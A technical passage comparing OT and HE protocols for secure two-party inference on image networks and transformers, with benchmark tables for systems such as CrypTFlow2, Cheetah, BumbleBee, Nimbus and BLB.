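| | Cheetah | 496 ms | 663 ms | 2.72 MiB |
| Truncation | CrypTFlow2 | 544 ms | 1,914 ms | 34.57 MiB |
| | Cheetah | 432 ms | 655 ms | 2.86 MiB |
| Truncation, sign known | CrypTFlow2 | 213 ms | 716 ms | 14.09 MiB |
| | Cheetah | 31 ms | 101 ms | 0.16 MiB |

The data sent for a comparison fell by a factor of nearly 12, but the time fell by only 13% on the LAN, because the extra computation in silent OT leaves little gain on a link that was already fast. Truncation with a known sign became about seven times faster on both links, because that protocol also needs far fewer OTs.

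Silent OT reduces traffic in the nonlinear layers of both backends, so a comparison that uses the older OT extension includes several gigabytes that neither backend would need to send today. Cheetah's protocols date from 2022 and may not be the most efficient available in 2026.

### Rounds against volume

The number of rounds in a ReLU layer doesn't grow with its width, because the ReLUs are independent and the parties can combine the messages for the same step of every ReLU into one. ResNet50's widest ReLU layer has 802,816 values and takes the same number of rounds as a single ReLU. The total number of rounds depends on how many layers the parties process in sequence.

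ResNet50 has 49 ReLU layers. With 9 rounds per layer and 40 milliseconds per round, the parties wait about 18 seconds on Rathee and colleagues' WAN, out of the 124 seconds measured for the HE backend's ReLUs. The 9 rounds apply to a 32-bit prime. ResNet50 uses wider numbers, which need one more level in the tree with 4-bit blocks and raise the wait to about 20 seconds. On the LAN, the wait is under a tenth of a second.

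Sending the data accounts for most of the remaining time. Rathee and colleagues' code balances the traffic so that both parties send at once. At 40 megabytes per second, transferring 8.55 GiB this way takes about 115 seconds, compared with 230 if it all went in one direction. Adding 18 seconds for the rounds gives 133, close to the measured 124. The same method gives 33 seconds for SqueezeNet, which took 50, and 213 for DenseNet121, which took 256. These estimates are within about a third of the measured times, but they depend on the protocol sending in both directions at once.

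Data volume matters more than delay when each round sends more data than the link can carry during one round's delay. This WAN carries 40 MB per second, or 1.6 MB during the 40 ms delay. ResNet50's ReLUs send about 21 MB per round on average, so volume matters more for them.

With silent OT, the parties instead spend more time waiting on network rounds than sending data. By Huang and colleagues' formulas, a 37-bit ReLU modulo a power of two needs about 550 bits of communication, so all of ResNet50's ReLUs together need about 0.6 GB. Sending that in both directions at once takes about 8 seconds on the same WAN, while 49 layers of 8 rounds each require about 16 seconds of waiting. A protocol with fewer rounds would therefore speed up these layers more than extra bandwidth, which would help little.

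In *BlindStep*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied two parties who hold shares of 256 scored candidates and keep the best five without revealing the scores. This is not neural network inference, but it also consists largely of secure comparisons. They implemented the task in several ways with MP-SPDZ, ran both parties on one server, and timed only the online phase. For the WAN, they emulated a 100-millisecond round trip and 100 megabits per second.

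| Method | LAN | WAN | Data sent | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue of five, on shares of individual bits | 0.72 s | 1,786 s | 10.7 MB | 35,587 |
| Full sort, on additive shares | 7.66 s | 1,028 s | 1,039.9 MB | 20,723 |

The queue was ten times faster on the LAN and sent about a hundredth of the data, but it was 1.7 times slower on the WAN. Its rounds, at 50 milliseconds each, add up to 1,779 seconds, nearly the whole running time. It needs so many rounds because each candidate has to pass five places one after another while the next candidate waits. It sends about 300 bytes per round on a link that could carry 625,000 in the same time. Even the full sort sends only 50,000 bytes per round, so delay dominates its running time too.

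When Liu and colleagues cut the round trip from 100 to 25 milliseconds, the full sort was still 1.38 times faster than the queue. With 2,048 candidates and the original 100 milliseconds, it was only 1.14 times faster because it then sent more than 15 GB. The queue was slower in each of these WAN tests even though it sent less data.

Image networks avoid this because each layer has thousands of independent values. A network with many narrow layers, or a step in which each comparison depends on the previous one, could still spend most of its time waiting.

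Network delay accounts for little of the difference in running time between the OT and HE backends. A linear layer takes two rounds with either backend, and the prime modulus adds two rounds to each ReLU layer. Over ResNet50's 49 ReLU layers, the extra rounds take about 4 seconds on the WAN, compared with the 55 seconds that the prime modulus added to the measured time.

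## Measured times for image networks on a LAN and a WAN

The main direct evidence on OT and HE for large image networks comes from a 2020 experiment in which Rathee and colleagues ran both CrypTFlow2 backends on the same three ImageNet networks. Each party had a four-core 3.7 GHz Intel Xeon machine with 16 GB of memory. Both machines were in Western Europe for the LAN tests (377 megabytes per second, 0.3-millisecond round trip). For the WAN tests, one was in the eastern United States (40 megabytes per second, 80-millisecond round trip).

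| Network | Backend | LAN | WAN | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | OT | 44.3 s | 293.6 s | 26.07 GiB |
| | HE | 59.2 s | 156.6 s | 5.27 GiB |
| ResNet50 | OT | 619.4 s | 3,611.6 s | 370.84 GiB |
| | HE | 545.8 s | 936.0 s | 32.43 GiB |
| DenseNet121 | OT | 371.4 s | 2,257.7 s | 217.19 GiB |
| | HE | 463.2 s | 1,124.7 s | 35.56 GiB |

HE was faster than OT in every WAN run, by a factor of 1.9 for SqueezeNet, 2.0 for DenseNet121 and 3.9 for ResNet50. On the LAN, HE took 34% longer than OT on SqueezeNet and 25% longer on DenseNet121, but OT took 13% longer than HE on ResNet50.

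Choosing the slower backend adds much more time on the WAN. It added between 15 and 92 seconds on the LAN, while choosing OT on the WAN added more than two minutes for SqueezeNet, 19 minutes for DenseNet121 and 45 minutes for ResNet50. Rathee and colleagues write that CrypTFlow2 can run all three networks within 10 minutes on the LAN and 20 on the WAN. The HE backend alone stays within both limits, while the OT backend exceeds both on ResNet50 and the WAN limit on DenseNet121. Rathee and colleagues give a single time for each run and don't report how much the times varied, so the 13% gap for ResNet50 on the LAN is the least certain of the six results.

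### Data limits one backend and computation the other

On the LAN, the OT backend took about 1.7 seconds per GiB for all three networks, although ResNet50 requires 14 times as much communication as SqueezeNet. This rate is roughly 630 to 640 megabytes per second, more than four fifths of the link's capacity with both parties sending at full speed. A faster processor could therefore have saved at most about a sixth of the time, even on this fast link.

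The HE backend, by contrast, spent most of its LAN time on computation. Sending ResNet50's 32.43 GiB in one direction at 377 megabytes per second would take 92 seconds, but the run took 546 seconds, so computation accounted for at least 83% of the time. The same calculation gives at least 75% for SqueezeNet and 78% for DenseNet121. The ReLU layers, timed separately, took 5% to 9% of the total, so most of the computation was probably in the convolutions.

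Moving to the WAN made the OT backend about six times slower and the HE backend 1.7 to 2.6 times slower. Much of the data that the HE backend sends is not ciphertext. For ResNet50, ReLUs account for 8.55 of the 32.43 GiB sent. If truncation accounts for more than half, as Huang and colleagues estimate for CrypTFlow2, less than a quarter is left for the encrypted inputs and outputs.

The stated bandwidths don't fully explain the OT times. At 377 megabytes per second in one direction, ResNet50's 370.84 GiB would take 1,056 seconds on the LAN, but the run took 619. Either the OT code sent data both ways at once, as the ReLU code does, or the link was faster than stated. On the WAN, the link must have been faster. At 40 megabytes per second, the data would take 2 hours and 46 minutes in one direction, or 83 minutes using both directions at once, but the whole run took 60 minutes. Several threads,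 each with its own connection, may together have got more bandwidth than a test over a single connection would show.

### Why the size of the network is not enough

The three networks differ in several ways that affect the comparison. Their parameters are the weights and other learned numbers.

| Network | Parameters | Convolution layers | ReLUs | Bit width | OT data ÷ HE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
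| SqueezeNet | 1.2 million | 26 | 2.0 million | 32 | 4.9 |
| DenseNet121 | 8 million | 121 | 15.1 million | 32 | 6.1 |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 53 | 9.0 million | 37 | 11.4 |

Parameter count alone can't predict which backend is faster, because the faster backend for SqueezeNet and DenseNet121 changes between the LAN and the WAN. It also predicts traffic poorly. DenseNet121 has less than a third of ResNet50's parameters, but it generates 59% as much OT traffic and slightly more HE traffic. It has two thirds more ReLUs than ResNet50, and the HE backend's traffic depends heavily on the number of values passed between layers.

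The table's LAN times alone can't show whether OT lost on ResNet50 because of the network's size or its bit width, since ResNet50 is both the largest network and the only one with 37-bit numbers. Rathee and colleagues attribute the result to the bit width, because the traffic of OT linear layers grows with its square. A rough calculation supports them. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) puts one ResNet50 inference at about 4.1 billion operations, which by the usual convention means multiply-adds. At 703 bits per multiplication, the masked products come to about 336 GiB, or nine tenths of the measured traffic.

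With 32-bit numbers, each multiplication would take 528 bits of communication, and the total would fall by about 84 GiB. At the speed measured on the LAN, that would save 140 seconds and cut the OT backend's time to about 480 seconds, compared with 546 for HE. The HE backend would also gain a little, but its ReLUs took only 28 seconds in total. OT would probably have been faster in all three LAN runs if ResNet50 had kept its accuracy at 32 bits.

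### The HE backend on newer software

Two years later, Huang and colleagues reran the HE backend as a baseline for Cheetah. They used the same updated encryption library, cloud machines and links as in their single-layer tests, but with four threads instead of one. Their LAN, at 384 megabytes per second, was nearly the same as the one from 2020.

| LAN time | OT, 2020 | HE, 2020 | HE, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
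| SqueezeNet | 44.3 s | 59.2 s | 41.1 s |
| ResNet50 | 619.4 s | 545.8 s | 295.7 s |
| DenseNet121 | 371.4 s | 463.2 s | 296.2 s |

The HE times fell by 31% to 46%, and all three are now below the OT times from 2020. OT's lead on the LAN may therefore have come from slow HE software rather than a lasting advantage.

This comparison is not controlled, because Huang and colleagues didn't run the OT backend. Both the processor and the library changed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from each. The number settings also differed. Rathee and colleagues used 32 bits for SqueezeNet and DenseNet121, while Huang and colleagues list a 37-bit modulus for the HE backend and a scale of 12 for every network. SqueezeNet's traffic rose from 5.27 to 5.9 GiB and ResNet50's fell from 32.43 to 29.2 GiB, so the two teams did not run identical programs.

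Most of these differences would probably not make OT the faster backend. Its LAN times depended mainly on the link, and the new link was only 2% faster. With 37-bit numbers, the masked products for SqueezeNet and DenseNet121 would grow by a third. But SqueezeNet's margin is only 3 seconds, and a different machine could reverse it.

The choice of LAN matters more. A bandwidth of 377 megabytes per second (about 3 gigabits per second) is slow for two machines in one data centre. Huang, Maeng and Suh assume 1 gigabyte per second for their slower LAN and 50 for their faster one. A faster link would help the OT backend more than the HE backend, as long as the processors could keep up.

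### Cheetah's results for whole networks

Huang and colleagues compared Cheetah with the updated HE backend on the same machines. Their WAN had a bandwidth of 44 megabytes per second and a round-trip time of 40 milliseconds. They also ran SecureQ8, a system that relies on a third party. They count a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes, so their data figures are comparable with those above.

| Network | System | LAN | WAN | Data sent |
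|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | CrypTFlow2, HE backend | 41.1 s | 147.2 s | 5.9 GB |
| | Cheetah | 16.0 s | 39.1 s | 0.5 GB |
| | SecureQ8, three parties | 4.4 s | 134.1 s | 0.8 GB |
| ResNet50 | CrypTFlow2, HE backend | 295.7 s | 759.1 s | 29.2 GB |
| | Cheetah | 80.3 s | 134.7 s | 2.3 GB |
| | SecureQ8, three parties | 32.6 s | 379.2 s | 3.8 GB |
| DenseNet121 | CrypTFlow2, HE backend | 296.2 s | 929.0 s | 35.4 GB |
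| | Cheetah | 79.3 s | 177.7 s | 2.4 GB |
| | SecureQ8, three parties | 22.5 s | 342.6 s | 4.6 GB |

Cheetah was 2.6 to 3.7 times faster than the HE backend on the LAN and 3.8 to 5.6 times faster on the WAN. It sent 12 to 15 times less data. These gains come from the whole design, not just the new HE method.

Even with the same silent OT, the OT backend would be slower than Cheetah on links like these, because the server would still have to send the masked products, about 336 GiB for ResNet50. Sending them would take about 470 seconds even if both directions of the LAN were fully used, nearly six times as long as Cheetah's whole inference.

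With Cheetah, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 took about the same time on the LAN, but DenseNet121 took 43 seconds longer on the WAN. Its extra 0.1 GB of data accounts for only 2 or 3 of those seconds. The rest is probably time spent waiting for messages, because DenseNet121 has more than twice as many convolution layers, with a ReLU between most of them. When a protocol sends this little data, the neural network's depth affects WAN time as much as its traffic does.

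SecureQ8, the three-party system, was 2.5 to 3.6 times faster than Cheetah on the LAN, which indicates how much time two parties could save on a fast link by trusting a third. On the WAN, SecureQ8 was 1.9 to 3.4 times slower than Cheetah, partly because its code supports only 64-bit and 128-bit numbers and sends more data.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

SecONNds, a 2025 two-party system that prepares its random OTs in advance, is designed for ImageNet networks. With 37-bit numbers, SqueezeNet took 3.6 seconds on CPUs and 2.8 seconds with a GPU for the HE work, and the parties sent 420 MiB. Cheetah took 16.0 seconds, more than four times as long, and sent slightly more data.

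However, the 3.6 seconds leave out the 8.3 seconds the parties spend producing OTs beforehand, so the total is about 12 seconds. SecONNds also used 16 threads for the preparation alone, compared with Cheetah's four for everything. A server with idle time between requests would see most of the speedup, but a busy one might see little. The short times also depend on a fast link, since sending 420 MiB over Huang and colleagues' WAN would take between 5 and 10 seconds.

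OptiPrime, from September 2026, has the lowest ResNet-50 time among these systems, at 14.6 seconds. Cheetah's time from 2022 is 5.5 times as long, but Yu and colleagues ran OptiPrime with 16 threads, an accelerator chip and 8-bit networks.

Yu and colleagues' own rerun of Cheetah gives a fairer comparison, since it used the same hardware and 8-bit networks. OptiPrime was up to 5.7 times faster on ordinary processors and up to 4.2 times faster when both systems had the accelerator. But they ran both systems with polynomials of N = 8,192 coefficients, which favors OptiPrime. Huang and colleagues designed Cheetah for N = 4,096, and it sends more data as N grows, while OptiPrime doesn't. In a separate WAN test with N = 4,096, OptiPrime was 2.4 times faster for ResNet-18 and 2.7 times faster for ResNet-50. A team that already runs Cheetah with its original settings should expect a gain closer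 to these figures.

Yu and colleagues also compared OptiPrime with two HE methods that pack numbers into slots. Orion, which they adapted from a system that runs the whole network under encryption, was 1.3 to 1.5 times slower on the LAN and 1.4 to 1.6 times slower on the WAN. Hyena sent about as little data as OptiPrime but needed more than ten times the computation. Hyena's designers had used N = 1,024, and the larger N in this comparison added rotations, so Hyena too may do better in its original setting.

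In tests by Yu and colleagues, using the 8-bit numbers lowered the top-1 accuracy of ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and two older networks by less than 0.3 percentage points. The accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, fell from 71.87% to 69.71%. Its owner would have to accept that loss, retrain the network or use wider numbers.

None of these newer comparisons includes OT for the linear layers. OptiPrime's baselines all use HE, as does Jaguar's main baseline, Cheetah. Recent designs that use OT for linear layers, such as EQO and UFO, are mainly for networks with very few bits per weight. Huang, Maeng and Suh criticise existing evaluations as narrow and fragmented, and they timed several approaches on the same hardware, with ResNet-50 among the networks tested. But they compared secret sharing with fully encrypted inference and left out systems that use HE only for linear layers,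 which they expect to fall between the two. The 2020 table is therefore still the best direct comparison of the two backends, although its times are far out of date.

### Networks for smaller images

Neither Rathee and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues compared the running times of OT and HE for the linear layers of networks the size of those used for MNIST (28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits) or CIFAR. Rathee and colleagues tested two CIFAR networks, MiniONN's and ResNet32, but only to compare their own nonlinear layers with Delphi's. SecureML compared OT and HE for training a linear regression.

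Huang and colleagues compared Cheetah with Delphi on the same two networks, using 41-bit numbers. Both systems use HE for linear layers, so the test doesn't compare HE with OT for those layers. Cheetah took 3.55 seconds on MiniONN's network and 15.95 seconds on ResNet32. Huang and colleagues took Delphi's times, about 110 and 200 seconds, from its paper. When Rathee and colleagues ran Delphi themselves in 2020, it took only 40.9 and 68.8 seconds. With those times, Cheetah's speedup falls from about 30-fold to 12-fold on MiniONN's network and from about 12-fold to 4-fold on ResNet32.

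Huang and colleagues measured a fully connected layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs under HE. There is no direct test of OT on such a small layer, so the OT figures below are rough estimates from the earlier traffic formula. They assume 37-bit numbers and the older OT extension, and they leave out computation.

| Method | LAN | WAN | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OT, estimated | 2 ms | 57 ms | 0.72 MiB |
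| CrypTFlow2's HE backend, measured | 17 ms | 60 ms | 0.50 MiB |
| Cheetah, measured | 4 ms | 51 ms | 0.11 MiB |

For a layer this small, the choice of method hardly matters on the WAN, because a single round trip takes 40 milliseconds with any of them. On the LAN, OT could well be the fastest, since HE still has to encrypt and process whole ciphertexts that are mostly empty.

Convolutions are different, even on small images. Huang, Maeng and Suh list ResNet-20, a CIFAR network, at 0.27 million parameters and about 0.04 billion operations. With 32-bit numbers, OT would send at least 2.5 GiB for the network's linear layers. At the rates measured in 2020, that would take about 4 seconds on the LAN and 25 on the WAN. Cheetah ran all of ResNet32, a deeper network, with 0.11 GB of traffic. By this estimate, HE would be clearly faster on the WAN even for a network with a hundredth of ResNet50's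 parameters, while either method could be faster on the LAN.

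## Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind language models, need larger matrix products than image networks, which makes OT much harder to justify for the linear layers. BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, takes about 10.9 billion multiplications by its weights to process 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 4.1 billion for ResNet50 to process one image.

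A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of blocks with the same structure. BERT-base uses 768 numbers per token and twelve blocks. Each block starts with attention, which moves information between tokens. It multiplies the input by three weight matrices to get the matrices Q, K and V, then multiplies Q by the transpose of K to score every pair of tokens. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the block multiplies these by V and then by a fourth weight matrix. The feed-forward part applies two more weight matrices, with GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, between them. Layer normalisation rescales the values between these steps.

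Attention is a new problem for the protocols because the query, key and value matrices all depend on the client's text, so neither party may see them. GELU and softmax involve exponentials and division, which take far more work than the single comparison in a ReLU. A model that generates text also has to run again for every token it produces.

### Multiplying two secret matrices

In the earlier example modulo 256, the client's share of x = 25 was 200 and the server's was 81. The shares of y = 10 were 90 and 176. The product of x and y is (200 + 81) × (90 + 176), which expands into four terms.

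| Term | Who knows the two numbers | Value modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 × 90 | The client knows both | 80 |
| 81 × 176 | The server knows both | 176 |
| 200 × 176 | One each | 128 |
| 81 × 90 | One each | 122 |

The four values add up to 506, which is 250 modulo 256, the product of 25 and 10. Each party computes one term alone. Computing each of the two cross terms is the same problem as multiplying the client's share by the server's weight, so the parties can use the same OT or HE protocol. The split also works for matrices, so a product of two secret matrices takes two runs of the protocol instead of one.

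In BERT-base with 128 tokens, the two attention products in a block take 25 million multiplications, or 50 million with both cross terms, while the weight matrices take 906 million. The attention products are therefore a small part of the work for short texts, but they grow with the square of the text's length, while the work for the weight matrices grows linearly.

### Why these systems use HE for the matrix products

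In their 2025 paper on the two-party system *BumbleBee*, Lu, Huang and colleagues timed several protocols on one product of a 128-by-768 matrix and a 768-by-768 matrix. Each machine used 25 threads. The LAN ran at 1 gigabit per second with a 0.5-millisecond round trip, and the slower link ran at 400 megabits per second with a 4-millisecond round trip.

| Protocol | 1 Gbit/s | 400 Mbit/s | Data sent |
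|---|---|---|---|
| OT, from the EzPC code | 159.98 s | 397.83 s | 18.41 GiB |
| HE with Cheetah-style encoding | 0.66 s | 1.06 s | 30.16 MiB |
| The same with an older compression method | 7.07 s | 7.85 s | 5.02 MiB |
| BumbleBee's HE | 0.51 s | 0.52 s | 5.02 MiB |

OT took about 300 times as long as BumbleBee's HE on the faster link and sent more than 3,700 times as much data. The earlier traffic formula gives 18.38 GiB for this product with 64-bit numbers. Sending that much data at 125 megabytes per second takes 158 seconds, so data transfer accounts for almost all of the OT time. Even with no computation, OT would need a link about 300 times as fast to match HE.

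Silent OT would save only 0.09 GiB of this traffic. Narrower numbers would save more, cutting it to about 6.2 GiB with 37 bits and to roughly 280 MiB with 2-bit weights, 4-bit activations and 16-bit sums. Even the smaller figure is more than 50 times BumbleBee's traffic. BERT-base's weight layers are equivalent to 144 products of this size. With 64-bit OT, they would require about 2.6 TiB of traffic and more than six hours on the faster link.

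*Iron* (2022), which introduced private inference for transformers between a client and a server, uses HE for these products, as do the later systems BOLT, BumbleBee, Nimbus and BLB. None of the main two-party transformer systems uses OT for them, though CipherGPT (2023) comes closest. Lu and colleagues describe its method as vector oblivious linear evaluation, a relative of silent OT that produces random products in bulk. The method saves data only when one dimension of the matrix reaches about ten million, so they consider it suitable only for models that generate text token by token.

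OT still handles the comparisons in all these systems. BOLT also uses it to multiply individual secret numbers inside GELU and softmax. According to Lu and colleagues, HE needs a fifth to a sixth of the communication that OT does for these multiplications, which is one reason BOLT sends much more data than BumbleBee.

### Three ways to arrange the HE products

*BOLT* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) packs numbers into slots, so its matrix products work modulo a prime, while its nonlinear protocols work modulo a power of two. The parties therefore have to convert their shares between the two moduli repeatedly, which adds communication.

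BumbleBee avoids these conversions by putting the numbers into polynomial coefficients, as Cheetah does. Cheetah also returns unwanted coefficients. BumbleBee uses automorphisms to cancel these and pack the useful ones together, as OptiPrime does for convolutions. The older compression method in the table picks out the useful coefficients one by one. BumbleBee's method clears all the unwanted ones together and shares automorphisms between ciphertexts, so it is 14 times faster while sending the same 5.02 MiB.

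In *Nimbus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the client and server swap roles. The server encrypts its weights once, during setup, and the client stores them. For each query, the client multiplies the encrypted weights by its own share of the input, subtracts a random mask and sends the result to the server. The server decrypts it and adds the product of the weights and its own share, which it can compute without encryption. This takes one message instead of two, because the client no longer sends an encrypted input. The encrypted weights can be reused because the weights stay the same from query to query. The two matrices multiplied in attention change with every query, so *Nimbus* uses BumbleBee's protocol for those products.

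Nimbus requires the client to download encrypted weights, which take 1,260 MB per BERT-base block, or about 15 GB for all twelve. Li and colleagues found that, with the download counted, Nimbus overtook BumbleBee after about three queries and reached its full advantage after about 40. The download grows with the width of the model, reaching 3,360 MB per block at a width of 2,048. If this growth continued, a client would need to download roughly 200 GB for a model with 32 blocks and a width of 4,096, such as LLaMA-7B.

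None of these systems is designed for a client as small as a phone. Li and colleagues justify the extra storage by noting that existing protocols already expect the client to have about the same resources as the server, such as 64 virtual processor cores and 128 GB of memory.

### GELU and softmax

GELU is usually computed as 0.5x(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³))). The result is close to x for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. The parties can therefore use a polynomial for the curved middle part, x to the right of it, and zero to the left. They compute the polynomial with secure multiplications and select the correct piece with secure comparisons.

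Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The parties first subtract the largest score from every score, so each input to the exponential is zero or negative. BumbleBee approximates exp(x) as (1 + x/64)^64, which takes six successive squarings, and returns zero for very negative inputs. For x = −1, the approximation gives 0.365, compared with the true value of 0.368.

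Squaring a secret number takes half the work of multiplying two different ones, because the two cross terms are equal and the parties can compute one and double it. Lu and colleagues choose their polynomials and order of operations to use squares wherever possible. They also combine the three comparisons that select the right piece of GELU, which cuts its computation time by about 35%.

The systems use different approximations. BLB, described below, takes its GELU from BOLT and its softmax from BumbleBee.

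| System | Curved part of GELU | Exponential in softmax |
|---|---|---|
| BOLT | Degree 4, from −2.7 to 2.7 | Integer-only approximation |
| BumbleBee | Degree 3 from −5 to −1.97, then degree 6 up to 3 | Six squarings, zero below about −13 |
| Nimbus | Degree 2, from about −2.1 to 0.2 | Degree 3, zero below about −4 |

Nimbus uses the simplest curves because Li and colleagues fitted them to the inputs that occur in practice. In one layer of BERT-base, the inputs to GELU clustered around −3, and fewer than 10% were above zero. The approximation is therefore poor where inputs are rare. With the breakpoints in the table, Nimbus returns 0.5 instead of 0.35 for an input of 0.5, an error of about 0.15. BumbleBee's largest error is about 0.015.

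The simpler curves also let these functions use 32-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones, because smaller powers lose less precision. Across eight language tasks, the average score fell from 83.12 to 82.53, then recovered to 83.04 after fine-tuning (a short period of further training). BumbleBee scored 83.11 without fine-tuning. Li and colleagues estimated the distribution of inputs from 512 tokens of training text, so a team whose users write very different text should retest accuracy.

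The following figures are for one BERT-base block with 128 tokens. They leave out the attention products and layer normalisation.

| Part of the block | Iron | BumbleBee | Nimbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with weights | 277.7 MB, 8 rounds | 55.2 MB, 8 rounds | 32.0 MB, 4 rounds |
| Softmax | 689.5 MB, 110 rounds | 354.3 MB, 70 rounds | 115.4 MB, 60 rounds |
| GELU | 283.9 MB, 65 rounds | 185.1 MB, 46 rounds | 53.2 MB, 24 rounds |

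In BumbleBee, the layers with weights account for 9% of this traffic. Li and colleagues timed whole Transformer blocks on two links, one with 3 gigabits per second and a 1-millisecond round trip, the other with 400 megabits per second and a 10-millisecond round trip. Nimbus was 2.7 to 4.7 times faster than BumbleBee. For the layers with weights alone, it was 7.2 to 12.5 times faster on the first link and 2.9 to 4.0 times faster on the second. These speedups don't include the one-time download.

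### Truncation and conversion

*Breaking the Layer Barrier* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 80% of BumbleBee's traffic comes from truncation and from conversions between HE ciphertexts and secret shares. This fits the table above, because GELU and softmax contain many secret multiplications. For each one, the parties convert shares into ciphertexts and back, then truncate the result.

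In BumbleBee's run of GPT-2, a language model about the same size as BERT-base, matrix products accounted for about 16% of the data sent but 56% of the time on a 1-gigabit link.

BLB, proposed by Xu and colleagues, reduces the number of conversions. Once polynomials replace GELU and the other functions, much of the remaining computation is addition and multiplication, which the server can do under encryption. BLB therefore lets the server keep working on the same ciphertexts across layer boundaries. For example, it fuses the end of a layer normalisation, the weight matrix multiplication after it and the start of a GELU into one encrypted computation. The parties return to secret shares only for comparisons and similar nonlinear operations. Compared with BOLT and BumbleBee, BLB cuts the communication for conversions by 55% and eliminates the communication for truncation.

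Longer encrypted computations increase the scale of the values. Without truncation, three squarings raise it from 13 bits to 104, and BFV ciphertexts have to grow to hold the result. BLB instead uses CKKS, an HE scheme for approximate arithmetic that can reduce the scale after each multiplication. For two of BLB's five groups of fused operations, BFV would have needed polynomials larger than Microsoft's SEAL library supports.

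Fusion also means the server multiplies Q and K while both are encrypted, instead of splitting the product into cross terms. Earlier methods for this needed many rotations. For the QK product in BERT-large, BOLT used 14,302 rotations and took 24.0 seconds, while BLB used 640 and took 1.7 seconds.

Xu and colleagues also found a security flaw in how MP2ML, an earlier system, converts CKKS ciphertexts into shares. Several other systems adopted the same method. The server draws a uniformly random mask but then encodes it with a Fourier transform, which clusters its values around zero. With 8,192 coefficients, most of the encoded values fall within a range about 1/360 as wide as the modulus, so a large result may not be fully hidden and can leak information about the weights. BLB instead draws the encoded mask itself at random from the full range, which hides the result completely. A team that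 uses an older hybrid system with CKKS should check which method that system uses.

### Whole models on different links

Xu and colleagues reran BOLT and BumbleBee on the same machines as BLB, with 64 CPU threads and, in some runs, an Nvidia A100 GPU for homomorphic encryption. These are the total times for BERT-base with 128 tokens. The column headings give bandwidth and round-trip time.

| System | HE runs on | 1 Gbit/s, 0.3 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 4 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 80 ms | Data sent |
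|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | CPU | 22.1 min | 85.0 min | 130.0 min | 63.6 GB |
| BumbleBee | CPU | 5.0 min | 12.3 min | 22.1 min | 5.8 GB |
| BLB | CPU | 6.1 min | 10.5 min | 17.2 min | 3.0 GB |
| BOLT | GPU | 15.5 min | 77.9 min | 122.7 min | 63.6 GB |
| BumbleBee | GPU | 4.3 min | 11.6 min | 21.3 min | 5.8 GB |
| BLB | GPU | 2.5 min | 6.6 min | 13.2 min | 3.0 GB |

BLB sends 21 times less data than BOLT and about half as much as BumbleBee. Most of the gain over BOLT comes from silent OT, because BOLT uses the older OT extension. When Xu and colleagues gave both systems the same kind of OT, BLB sent only about four times less data. BumbleBee already uses silent OT, so the twofold gain over it better measures the benefit of fusion.

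Without a graphics processor, BLB was slower than BumbleBee on the fastest link because fused computations need larger ciphertexts and more work. It was faster on both slower links, where halving the data mattered more. The pattern was the same on BERT-large, which is roughly three times as big. On the fastest link, BumbleBee took 10.6 minutes and BLB 15.1 without a graphics processor. With one, BumbleBee took 9.7 minutes and BLB 6.6.

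The absolute times depend heavily on who measured them. Lu and colleagues also used a 1-gigabit link and machines with 64 virtual cores, but they timed BERT-base at 2.55 minutes for BumbleBee and 8.89 for BOLT, about half the times in the table or less. The ratio between the two systems varies less. BOLT took 3.5 times as long as BumbleBee in their tests and 4.4 times as long in those of Xu and colleagues.

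Counting rounds also underestimates the effect of delay. BumbleBee's 124 rounds per block in the earlier table come to about 1,500 for BERT-base, so raising the round trip from 4 to 80 milliseconds should add about a minute, but it added almost ten minutes. Some of the difference must come from steps that the count omits, such as attention and layer normalisation, and long delays may also have slowed individual connections.

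### One run for every token

The largest language models in these tests have 7 billion parameters, while some open models in 2026 have hundreds of billions. Lu and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B with BumbleBee on an eight-token prompt. Generating one token took 7.96 minutes and 6.27 GiB of communication on the 1-gigabit link. Sending that much data over this link takes less than a minute, so computation took most of the time. At this rate, a 300-token answer would take about 40 hours.

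One way to reduce the time is to run the private model less often. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) builds on the observation that processing several tokens takes almost as long as processing one, because the number of rounds stays the same and a single token's 768 or 2,048 values leave most of an 8,192-value ciphertext empty. For FLAN-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, a step with eight tokens took 1.2 times as long as a step with one, and a step with 16 took 1.5 times as long.

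The client runs a small public model on its own machine to guess the next few tokens. The parties then check all the guesses in a single secure run of the private model and keep those before the first rejection. The run also produces one further token, so even if the private model rejects every guess, the client still gets one token, as it would without guessing.

The parties decide whether to accept a guessed token by comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to it. If the public model assigns it 0.5 and the private model assigns it 0.3, they accept it with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. This rule, combined with a correction when they replace a rejected token, makes the final text follow the private model's probabilities exactly, so guessing doesn't reduce quality.

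The two parties hold shares of the private model's probabilities for all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the client uses OT to select the probability of its guessed token without revealing the token. Division is slow in secure protocols, so the parties check the guess with multiplication. If the client guessed a token with probability 0.5 and the private model gives it probability 0.3, the client draws a random number r between 0 and 1, and the parties reject the token if r × 0.5 is greater than 0.3. On a 1-gigabit link with a 10-millisecond delay in each direction, checking four guesses this way took 1.19 seconds, compared with 14.78 seconds for a straightforward version.

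The gain depends on how often the private model accepts a guess. Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, accepted 30% to 58% of the guesses from a 160-million-parameter model, depending on the task. Training the small model to imitate Vicuna-7B raised the acceptance rate to between 59% and 69%. Across three pairs of models and two network links, the method made text generation 2.1 to 6.0 times faster.

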